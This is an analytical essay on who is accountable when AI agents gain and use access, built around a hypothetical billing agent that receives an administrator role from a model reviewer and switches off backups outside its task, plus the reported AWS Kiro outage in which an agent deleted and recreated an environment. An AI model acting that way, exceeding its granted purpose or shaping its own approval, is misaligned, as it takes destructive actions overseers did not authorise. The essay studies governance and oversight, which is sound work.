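This is largely right about reviewers that the requesting agent doesn't control. A company can act only through others, and a decision is still the company's even if the person or model that made it chose badly. But an approval counts as the company's only if it falls within the power the company gave the reviewer. If a bank lets a loan officer approve loans up to $50,000, a foolish $40,000 loan that the officer approves is the bank's decision, but a $60,000 loan isn't, however sensible.

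Whether the administrator role fell within that power depends on the reviewer's instructions. If they ruled out administrator roles, the reviewer had no authority to grant one. If the instructions were to grant whatever seemed necessary, the reviewer used its power badly but did not exceed it, so the company did authorise the role. It also depends on who set up the reviewer, because an engineer with no authority over the customer database can't give a reviewer the power to open it.

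Even if the objection succeeds for the role, it doesn't cover the backups, because the agent requested access to read a bill and the reviewer granted the role for that purpose. A plumber who is lent a building's master key to reach one flat can enter the others but has no right to. The objection would be stronger if the reviewer had told the agent to look after the company's cloud account, because the agent could then reasonably have read the grant as covering the backups. Stating the purpose in the grant removes most of the doubt about what it covers.

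*First Energy* doesn't help the defender either, because it protected a customer who had relied on how the bank presented its manager. The billing agent is not an outsider who needs protection from the company, so the reviewer's apparent authority towards others can't justify what the agent did on the company's behalf.

The objection fails completely if the requesting agent wrote the reviewer's instructions. The approval then comes from the agent, just as Chia's board resolutions came from Chia. The company may have installed the reviewer, but it didn't choose the rules the reviewer applied.

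A company can also make a reviewer's appointment so broad that it means very little. Under the Restatement, a principal can consent in advance to acts that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty, but the consent must concern a specific act, or acts of a specified type that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. This rule is about conflicts of interest, not access, but it is a sensible test for a reviewer's appointment. An appointment to "decide requests to read billing records" passes the test. If the reviewer is told to "approve whatever the agents need", the appointment specifies no type of act, so it is weak evidence that the company agreed to any particular grant.

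### If the company kept the benefit

Another possible defence is that the company accepted the agent's work. The manager kept the bill, and the company paid less for storage once the backups stopped. If it willingly took the savings, perhaps it can't complain that the change was unauthorised.

Ratification is a principal's later acceptance of an act that someone did on the principal's behalf without authority. Courts generally treat a ratified act as though the principal had authorised it from the start. A principal can ratify an act in words or through conduct, and keeping a benefit from it can be enough. Ratification fits the argument about the source of authority, because the authority still comes from the principal, though after the act.

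But a principal normally has to know the material facts before it can ratify an agent's act. The manager who kept the bill didn't know that the backups were off. The manager had also asked for the bill, so by keeping it they accepted nothing beyond what they had requested. The company hasn't ratified the change either if it noticed only that its storage costs had fallen, but it probably has if its engineers learned what the agent had done and left the backups off to save money. A company would find it harder to plead ignorance if it knew its agent often made changes nobody had asked for and chose not to look at them.

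A principal that keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act may also have to return it, even without ratifying the act. In the Singapore case, the brewery had never authorised Chia to borrow, but the trial judge ordered it to repay one bank S$347,671 in restitution, the return of a benefit that a party has no right to keep. The judge rejected the banks' other claims.

The party that ratifies must be entitled to do so. In a company dispute that later reached the Privy Council, a lower court held that a board had not validly ratified an agreement because too few directors attended its meeting. If even a board can fail to ratify, a note from the billing agent that it has "reviewed and accepted" its own change has no effect. A model reviewer can ratify the change afterwards only if the company gave it the power to accept such changes on the company's behalf.

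The billing agent had no authority to switch off the backups when it did so, even if the company later validly ratifies the change. Nothing guaranteed at the time that anyone would accept it. The company may accept the result, but it still has to explain to its auditor or its customers why an agent could act first and depend on ratification afterwards.

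## Who answers when no person took the decision

A model made the billing agent an administrator, and the agent switched off the backups. Nobody at the company made either decision. If an auditor asks who is to blame, the finance manager, the engineers and the model's vendor can all truthfully say they knew nothing about it until afterwards.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody is to blame for some of the things machines do. Applied to the administrator role, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

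1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody knew about this grant or had control over it.
3. Therefore nobody is to blame for it.

Matthias began with ordinary machines, whose operating instructions establish who is in control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that learns during use may fit neither case. Matthias imagined an office lift that adapts to passenger traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias expected this gap in responsibility to widen, because people would find such machines too useful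 to give up.

The model behind an AI agent usually doesn't change while the agent works, but the agent's actions depend on what it finds. The billing agent discovered only during the task that the backups were expensive, so nobody could have predicted exactly what it would do about them.

### How much control blame requires

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. But people rarely have complete control over anything. A driver can't control when a worn tyre bursts, but can still be blamed for not replacing it.

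"Control" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means complete control, the second premise is true but the first is false, because the driver does deserve blame. If it means enough control to prevent the outcome by taking reasonable care, the first premise is plausible but the second is false in the billing example. An engineer could have added a fixed rule against granting administrator roles, which would have worked no matter how unpredictable the reviewing model was.

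The same problem arises with knowledge. Matthias requires a person to know the particular facts surrounding their action. Taken strictly, this would excuse someone who lends a friend a car without checking the brakes. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) examines a less demanding condition, that the person must believe they could have avoided responsibility for the outcome by acting differently. An engineer who knew that limiting the reviewer would prevent excessive grants could meet this condition without knowing about the billing agent's request, but an engineer who never thought about the risk would not. A company that doesn't want to reward inattention should ask what the engineer ought to have realised.

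Matthias considered whether statistics could supply the missing knowledge. He argued that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, a lift could still make an error, so the figure doesn't settle who is responsible. He is right that statistics can't predict a particular error, but people can be blamed for taking a risk without being able to make that prediction. A restaurant that leaves chicken out all afternoon is to blame if a customer falls ill, even though it couldn't know which one would. Similarly, a company that lets a model decide thousands of access requests knows that some of the grants will be excessive, even if it can't know which ones.

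Matthias also thought that human supervision was often impossible or too expensive. One of his examples is a cancer-diagnosis system for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. The billing agent's company would struggle to argue this for administrator roles. People are bad at checking long runs of routine prompts, but requests for administrator roles should be rare enough for someone to review each one properly.

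### Someone chose to let a model approve access

Tracing means looking for blame in an earlier choice, made when the person had enough knowledge and control. A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely by the time of a crash, but could have decided earlier not to drive. In the billing example, the earlier choice was someone's decision to let a model approve access.

Matthias comes close to this reply in a footnote. He accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers, but distinguishes this from responsibility for what the lift did. The earlier choice is more useful for a company to examine, because the company can still change it.

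Responsibility can be traced to a person only if they could have foreseen this kind of outcome and had a reasonable alternative. Both conditions hold for the granting of the administrator role, since model reviewers sometimes grant too much access and a rule against administrator roles would have been only a small burden. The case is weaker for the backups, because nobody would have guessed that the agent would switch them off. But an administrator can change almost any setting, so it was easy to foresee that the agent might make some unwanted change.

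Sometimes nobody at the company makes the earlier choice deliberately. Anthropic made model review the usual starting mode in Claude Code in 2026, so a team could begin using a model reviewer without discussing it. Responsibility then traces back to the vendor that chose the default and to the person at the company whose job was to check new defaults. If nobody had that job, it traces back to the manager who should have assigned it. The case for blaming someone is usually weaker the further back they are, because they could foresee less.

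*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses the related idea that AI systems often act jointly with people. When an adult and a child commit a robbery, the adult bears most of the responsibility even if the child holds the gun. The paper applies this to developers as well as users, because developers design and supervise their agents. The comparison fits the engineers who configured the billing agent better than it fits the finance manager, who only asked to see a bill.

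Members of the public also seem willing to hold people responsible for what autonomous systems do. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on how people judge the roles of users, AI systems and developers, and concludes that the results run counter to the responsibility gap. This doesn't refute Matthias's argument that blaming people who lack enough control is unjust, because people may be willing to assign blame unjustly.

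In one of the experiments, which involved two components of the same AI system, participants attributed more causality to the component closer to the outcome. If people judged the billing example the same way, they would focus more on the agent that switched off the backups than on the model that gave it the role or the engineer who set up that model.

### Answering without being at fault

Even if nobody did anything wrong, someone may have to answer for the outcome. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* notes that organisations or laws may designate an actor as accountable who was not directly responsible for the harm, because of that actor's money, ability to explain or position in a hierarchy. A hospital's director may have to answer for a surgical error even if they were not in the operating theatre. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) lists vicarious responsibility, in which one party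 answers for another's conduct, among the proposed legal solutions to the responsibility gap.

Inside a company, the agent's owner can answer for its decisions. The billing agent's owner would have to find out what happened, explain it to the auditor, restart the backups and prevent a repeat. The auditor would then have someone to question, even if Matthias is right that nobody is to blame.

It is fair to make someone answer for a decision they didn't take if they accepted the role in advance, had the power to carry it out, and face consequences that fit it. An owner who took every reasonable precaution might have to spend a week answering the auditor's questions or lose permission to run the agent, but the company should not discipline them as though they had been careless.

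### When nobody is to blame

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate has run together four problems. The first, Matthias's gap, concerns blame. The second is that people may be unable to explain their own decisions, as when a doctor relies on an opaque system for a diagnosis. The third is that citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public agency that uses a private contractor's software. The fourth is that people who design or use AI may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

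Naming an owner mainly helps by making sure someone knows that preventing harm is their job. The owner still can't explain why a model granted a role if the company kept no evidence of how the model decided.

Sometimes no one is to blame for a failure, and that is acceptable. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They argue that society can accept such failures if it has reduced the overall risk and the risk to each person, and if designers have made failures as rare as technically feasible. A company might be in this position if it had barred administrator roles, tested its reviewer carefully and checked the grants every week, and the reviewer then misread one unusual request. It would be wrong to blame someone just because the damage was serious.

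Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are unavoidable, but object that this argument assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care with AI. Engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but it is still unclear how far anyone can set them for AI. For access requests, there is no agreed error rate below which a model reviewer is good enough. This uncertainty is a weak excuse for the billing agent's company, which let a model grant administrator roles without any limit.

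Accepting responsibility gaps too readily also has drawbacks. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can avoid blame have less reason to take care, and that victims become less likely to receive compensation. Matthias has since turned his attention to powerful companies, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. The problem arises when so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose fault a failure was. Somebody may well be to blame in such a case, whereas nobody is to blame if Matthias's argument is right.

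*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which Nissenbaum co-wrote, explains that this happens at four levels. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions, and different groups of engineers build different parts of the software. That software depends on other software, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds more people, because companies often build on models that others have trained. The paper still treats tracing these harms as a technical challenge that people can address. An investigator with good records could find out who configured the billing agent's reviewer and who allowed administrator roles.

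Records help less if everyone acted reasonably. Suppose the engineer who set up the reviewer believed that the platform team, which runs the company's cloud account, had blocked administrator roles. The platform team believed that the reviewer would refuse requests for them. Each had good reason for its belief, and a perfect record would show only that both were mistaken. The fault may lie with a manager who never assigned anyone to check that the two arrangements worked together.

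### The moral crumple zone

When a failure has many contributors, people are tempted to blame the person closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers soon blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

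Elish describes a similar pattern after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. A preliminary federal report later described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. Uber's system also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking in autonomous mode.

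The people nearest to an accident may still have made serious mistakes. The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and Elish objects only to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Its operators had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain. By the time the press covered the accidents, investigators had spent months tracing them to a software error, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. Companies therefore have good reason to investigate an outage before announcing whose error caused it.

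The person nearest to an AI agent's action may be an employee whose login the agent used. IBM's *The accountability gap in autonomous AI* warns that agents that reuse a person's access token can shift liability onto someone who never approved the action. The nearest person may also be an employee who approved a dangerous request after dozens of harmless ones. Approval fatigue makes this mistake foreseeable, so whoever designed the approval process should answer for it too.

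People can make the opposite mistake and blame only the machine. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the harm but has no intentions. "The agent did it" may accurately describe what happened to the backups, but it leaves out everyone who made that possible.

### What owning an agent involves

An owner can also become a moral crumple zone if a company lists them beside an agent in a spreadsheet but gives them no control over the agent. Microsoft makes each agent's named owner responsible for approvals and incident response. To do this well, the owner needs a clear purpose for the agent, the power to limit and stop it, regular reviews, and a way to hand over the role.

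If a team owns the agent, one named member should still be answerable at any given time. Otherwise the problem of many hands reappears within the team.

The billing agent's written purpose might be "to answer questions about cloud spending by reading billing records". Changing the backups would clearly fall outside it. An agent's purpose also tends to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent read-only access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it more access than the new work requires. A written purpose gives the owner a reason to reconsider before granting more access.

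The power to stop an agent has to work in practice. Microsoft advises companies to build a fast shutdown that cancels the agent's credentials and tokens, and to practise using it. Closing the agent's window may not be enough if a sub-agent still holds a valid token. If only the platform team can cancel access, the owner needs a way to reach that team at night and the authority to require the cancellation.

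Aviation shows how responsibility and control can separate. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over it. But Elish argues that automation has spread control between pilots and software while leaving responsibility with the pilots. In an Airbus's normal flight mode, for example, the computers can overrule the pilot. An agent's owner is in a similar position if the company expects them to answer for the agent but lets someone else change its permissions without telling them.

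In a review, the owner checks whether the agent still needs its permissions. Microsoft recommends regular access reviews, the removal of unused permissions and new approval whenever the agent's work changes significantly. It also recommends looking at the agent's permissions together, because access to email, files and a code repository may be harmless separately but risky in combination. When a model approves requests, the owner should also read a sample of its recent grants, because nobody else may ever look at them.

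Microsoft covers the start and end of an agent's life, but neither Microsoft nor IBM gives a rule for what happens when an agent's owner leaves. A sensible rule would pass the agent to the departing owner's manager until a successor accepts it, and suspend the agent if nobody accepts by a set date. The successor should confirm the agent's purpose and permissions. The company should also keep a record of who owned the agent and when, because a successor who can explain the agent's current permissions may know nothing about a grant made a year earlier.

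IBM instead asks who owns the overall process and, where necessary, who consented while it was running. This helps when a task passes through several agents. Under Microsoft's scheme, the billing, triage and access agents described earlier could have three diligent owners, none of whom was responsible for how the agents worked together. Under IBM's approach, one person would answer for the whole path from request to grant, but an agent used in several processes might have nobody to review its permissions. A company with many connected agents therefore needs an owner for each agent and for each process. IBM's page promotes its identity products and gives no evidence of how well its approach works, but a company can use its questions without buying anything.

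### Shared agents and agents built by several teams

Some agents have no owner because nobody expected them to last. An employee sets one up for a trial, other departments find it useful, and a year later it has access to half the company's systems. Each department assumes that another department is responsible for it.

Until someone accepts ownership of such an agent, the manager who allowed it into live systems should count as its owner. If nobody can identify that manager, the company should reduce the agent's access to the minimum while it looks for an owner, and switch the agent off if it can't find one. Suspending it immediately would be safer but could stop work that people depend on. Either way, the departments that use the agent can't say that nobody is accountable, because their managers chose to rely on it.

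Ownership is harder to assign when one team builds an agent, another configures it and a third uses it. Suppose a company's AI team builds a general assistant, the finance systems team connects it to the cloud account and writes its instructions, and the finance department asks it questions. The finance systems team should normally be the owner, since it decides what the agent is for and what it can access.

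The AI team still has to answer for the assistant's general behaviour and for stating what it is unsuitable for. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* similarly distinguishes the duty of a software component's producer to explain the limits of appropriate use from the user's duty to check that the component suits the job. If the AI team can change the assistant after the finance systems team approves it, the AI team also has to give notice of important changes. The finance department answers for what it asks the agent to do.

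If several departments want the same assistant for different work, the company can give each its own copy, with a separate identity, set of permissions and owner. This takes more administration than sharing one agent, but it prevents one department's permissions from spreading to the others.

### Who answers for the billing agent

The table uses these distinctions to divide responsibility for the outcome in the billing example, assuming that the company had named an owner and that the agent used its own identity.

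| Party | What it controlled | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | The request for the bill | What they asked the agent to do |
| Agent's owner | The agent's purpose and reviews | Why the agent could act outside its purpose, and putting things right |
| Engineer who enabled model approval | The reviewer's instructions and limits | Why a model could grant an administrator role |
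| Platform team | Roles and safeguards in the cloud account | Why one role was enough to stop the backups |
| Model vendor | The model and its documentation | Whether the model worked as described, and any known weaknesses |

The owner has to give a full explanation even if the engineer also gives one. Blame doesn't have to be divided either, because two people can each be entirely at fault for their own carelessness. Compensation does have a fixed total, but legal rules decide who pays it.

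The finance manager deserves no blame for asking to see a bill, but would deserve some if they had told the agent to cut the bill by any means, or had noticed the change and ignored it.

The engineer is the person most likely to deserve blame for the grant of the administrator role, because they could have prevented it with one simple rule. How much blame they deserve depends partly on how free they were to decide. If a manager demanded model approval by Friday and refused to allow time for testing, much of the blame belongs to the manager.

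The owner is accountable for both the role and the backups, but may not be to blame for either. An owner who never wrote down a purpose or looked at the agent's permissions was careless. An owner who warned against unlimited model approval would still have to explain the outcome to the auditor, despite not having been careless.

The platform team could have required a second approval for switching off backups, no matter who asked. Its failure to do so is more serious if it knew that a model was granting roles, because it could then have expected some of those roles to be too broad.

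The vendor's responsibility depends mainly on what it told the company. If the vendor warned in its documentation that the model shouldn't decide high-risk requests alone, the company is responsible for letting it do so. If the vendor advertised a reviewer that refuses excessive permissions, but the model checked only whether a role granted enough access, the vendor is responsible for that claim.

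The company chose how to divide the work, so it answers for the whole outcome to customers whose data was at risk. Those customers don't have to work through this table to hold the company accountable.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in mainland China. The service helps customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, understand what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times and Amazon gave competing explanations for the outage in February 2026.

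The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro decided it was best to delete and recreate the environment in which the system ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

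Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

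| | Financial Times account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | AI tools were involved, but by coincidence |
| Permissions | Kiro had the operator's permissions | The employee had broader permissions than expected |
| Second approval | The engineers did not need one | Peer review for production access became mandatory afterwards |
| Main cause | Engineers let the agent act without intervention | User error and misconfigured access controls |

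Both accounts involve an AI tool and permissions broad enough to allow the interruption. The Financial Times reported that nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use, which suggests that it had not been required in every case before. In its published reply, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

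A second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so Amazon's new rule is compatible with either having caused the incident, though The Decoder argues that adding these safeguards only afterwards is hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation of user error. The rule does show that Amazon saw a weakness in its procedures, which one employee's error can't fully explain.

Amazon also argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but objected that in this case an AI agent made it. The broad permissions made the deletion possible, but if the Financial Times is right, it happened because the agent chose to delete the environment. Neither side has published evidence on whether an engineer working alone would have made the same choice.

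Kiro used permissions it inherited from the person operating it and, as far as anyone has reported, gained no new ones, so on the published facts it did not approve its own access. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so someone either approved the change or had configured Kiro not to ask. The public accounts don't establish which, but the engineer would deserve more blame for reading and approving a plan to delete the environment than for letting Kiro work on what looked like a routine repair.

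The phrase "user error" also leaves it unclear who made the error. If the user was the engineer running Kiro, someone else may have configured the engineer's role. That person would then have to explain why the role was so broad, and blaming the engineer would risk making them a moral crumple zone. If the engineer configured the role, the phrase is fairer, but the team in charge of production access would still have to explain why one person could make such a change alone.

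Amazon's managers also bear some responsibility. Engadget reports that they wanted 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week and tracked how many did. There is no evidence that this target caused the interruption, but managers who press staff to use an agent should make sure that its permissions are safe. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If that is true, it weakens any defence that nobody could have known.

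The employee said "outages" because the Financial Times also reported an earlier incident. Jacobs writes in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees connected it with Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, Amazon's position is that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon may therefore be disputing what the incident affected, not whether it happened.

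In the billing example, the company could argue with its model's vendor over responsibility. But Amazon built Kiro, employed the engineers and ran the access controls, so it answers to its customers whether the cause was "user error" or "AI". The distinction matters mainly for deciding what to fix and whether any employee deserves blame.

Amazon's account of a later problem spread responsibility more widely. After a series of outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon said that AI was involved in only one of them and was not the cause. According to Fortune (2026), it said that its systems had let one engineering team's mistake do more damage than they should have. On that explanation, the engineers answer for the mistake, and the people who run Amazon's systems answer for how far its effects spread.

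## What laws and official guidance require

Few laws mention an AI agent's request for access. The billing agent's company is bound mostly by older laws on negligence, contracts, accounting and computer misuse, which apply whether a person or a model approved the administrator role. Government agencies have also published advice about agents that is much more specific about approvals, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

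### Whether "the AI did it" is a defence

The best-known ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada didn't actually accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

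In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summed this up as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and people often attribute his wording to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

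The decision is narrower than people often assume. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot properly might do better. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal rather than a court, so courts don't have to follow it. The chatbot only gave information, so Rivers did not have to consider software that changes settings or grants permissions.

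In civil cases, California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" to the plaintiff. The statute has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers the vendor that built a model as well as the company that used it.

However, AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove a claim. One possible basis is the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that "any other person or entity" was at fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

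The billing agent's company would be barred from arguing that it isn't liable because the agent chose by itself to switch off the backups. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent that fetches bills to touch the backups. That defence resembles Matthias's argument that people aren't to blame for what they couldn't have known, except that a court would also ask what the company ought to have foreseen. The company could also blame its model's vendor, but it presumably couldn't assign a share of the fault to the agent, because the agent is neither a person nor an entity.

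### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and four of its articles deal with logs and human oversight, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds its own model reviewer can be both.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
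|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers with authority to act, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

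Article 14 requires human oversight suited to the system's risks and autonomy, but it doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act's closest equivalent to the banks' maker-checker rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

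None of these four duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. A summary by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties.

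A high-risk system already in use when the Act's duties for it take effect will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore install a system in November 2027 and avoid the new duties for a while. Companies often switch to newer models, so the length of that delay may depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, for example through role-specific training. This duty already applies to systems of every risk level. Employees who own agents or approve their requests are obvious people to train.

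Whether an access-granting agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Annex III doesn't list approving access to a company's own systems, so neither the billing agent nor its reviewer would normally be covered, even after December 2027. The Act doesn't classify systems by the permissions they hold, even though an agent with an administrator role can do a great deal of damage.

Some access systems might count as high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A model that reviews login requests at an electricity company would probably be excluded. A model that decides whether engineers may override a safety shutdown might not be,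 because its decisions directly affect physical safety.

Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. This could include a model reviewer that scores employees on their past conduct before letting them open a file, but a reviewer that decides only agents' requests doesn't evaluate workers. Systems that perform narrow, low-risk tasks can be exempt from Annex III, unless they profile people.

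An agent can also be part of a high-risk system. Suppose a recruitment agent ranks job applicants and gives itself access to their medical records. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the duties on logging and oversight would apply to that agent from December 2027. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks to people's health, safety or rights, and granting access to medical records would very likely be such an event.

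### Internal control over financial reporting

The US Securities Exchange Act requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that access to assets is permitted only with "management's general or specific authorization". Under a general authorisation, a manager doesn't have to decide every request, but the power to approve must still come from management. If an agent wrote its own reviewer's instructions, the company would struggle to show that management had authorised the agent's access.

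The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, using a recognised framework. Many larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. Most US companies use the framework from COSO, a group of accounting and auditing associations. This framework calls for companies to separate incompatible duties, and to use other controls where separation isn't practical.

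An agent that requests and approves its own access doesn't automatically break these rules, but it creates a weakness that the company has to address. The company could have someone who can't grant access review every grant each week. The review must happen soon enough to catch an error before it reaches the published accounts.

Under AS 2201, the binding US standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, a material weakness exists if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. An agent that can give itself permission both to add suppliers and to approve payments might create a material weakness even if it has never paid a false supplier. Read-only access to one invoice would be of little concern to the auditor. If managers find a material weakness, they must disclose it and can't report that the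 company's controls are effective.

These rules don't cover every important computer system. In its case against the software company SolarWinds, the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued that the law on accounting controls also covered cybersecurity, including controls on access to the company's network. A federal judge in New York rejected this in July 2024, reasoning that the law concerns financial accounting. The customer database and its backups would matter to the billing company's auditor mainly if the accounts depended on them, for example because the company calculated its revenue from the database.

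Neither the Exchange Act nor AS 2201 has a special rule for AI approvers. Under AS 2201, auditors should consider whether the person who performs a control has the authority and competence to do so. They may also rely on earlier tests of a fully automated control if they can confirm that the control hasn't changed. An AI approver fits neither approach well, because it isn't a person and it may decide two similar requests differently even when no one has changed the software.

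The audit regulator's staff published observations on generative AI in July 2024, after talking to audit firms and companies. The observations did not create requirements for AI approvers, so an auditor has to apply the general rules. A sensible test would sample the AI approver's decisions, as an auditor might for a human approver, and establish who can change its model or instructions. It would be hard to justify testing the AI approver once and assuming that it will keep making the same decisions.

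### When someone else owns the system

A company can decide what its agent may do with the company's own records, but not who may enter a supplier's system. The owner of a website or online service sets the conditions for using it, and a user's permission for an agent to act there doesn't count as the owner's.

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting over this difference in a California federal court. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

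On 9 March 2026, the trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop its assistant from entering customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The customers had given permission, but the judge held that Perplexity also needed Amazon's authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces this view to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case under which a platform can withdraw an outside company's access even if users consent. The appeals court suspended the order before deciding the appeal.

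The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant's design mattered because, on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions to that computer. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook.

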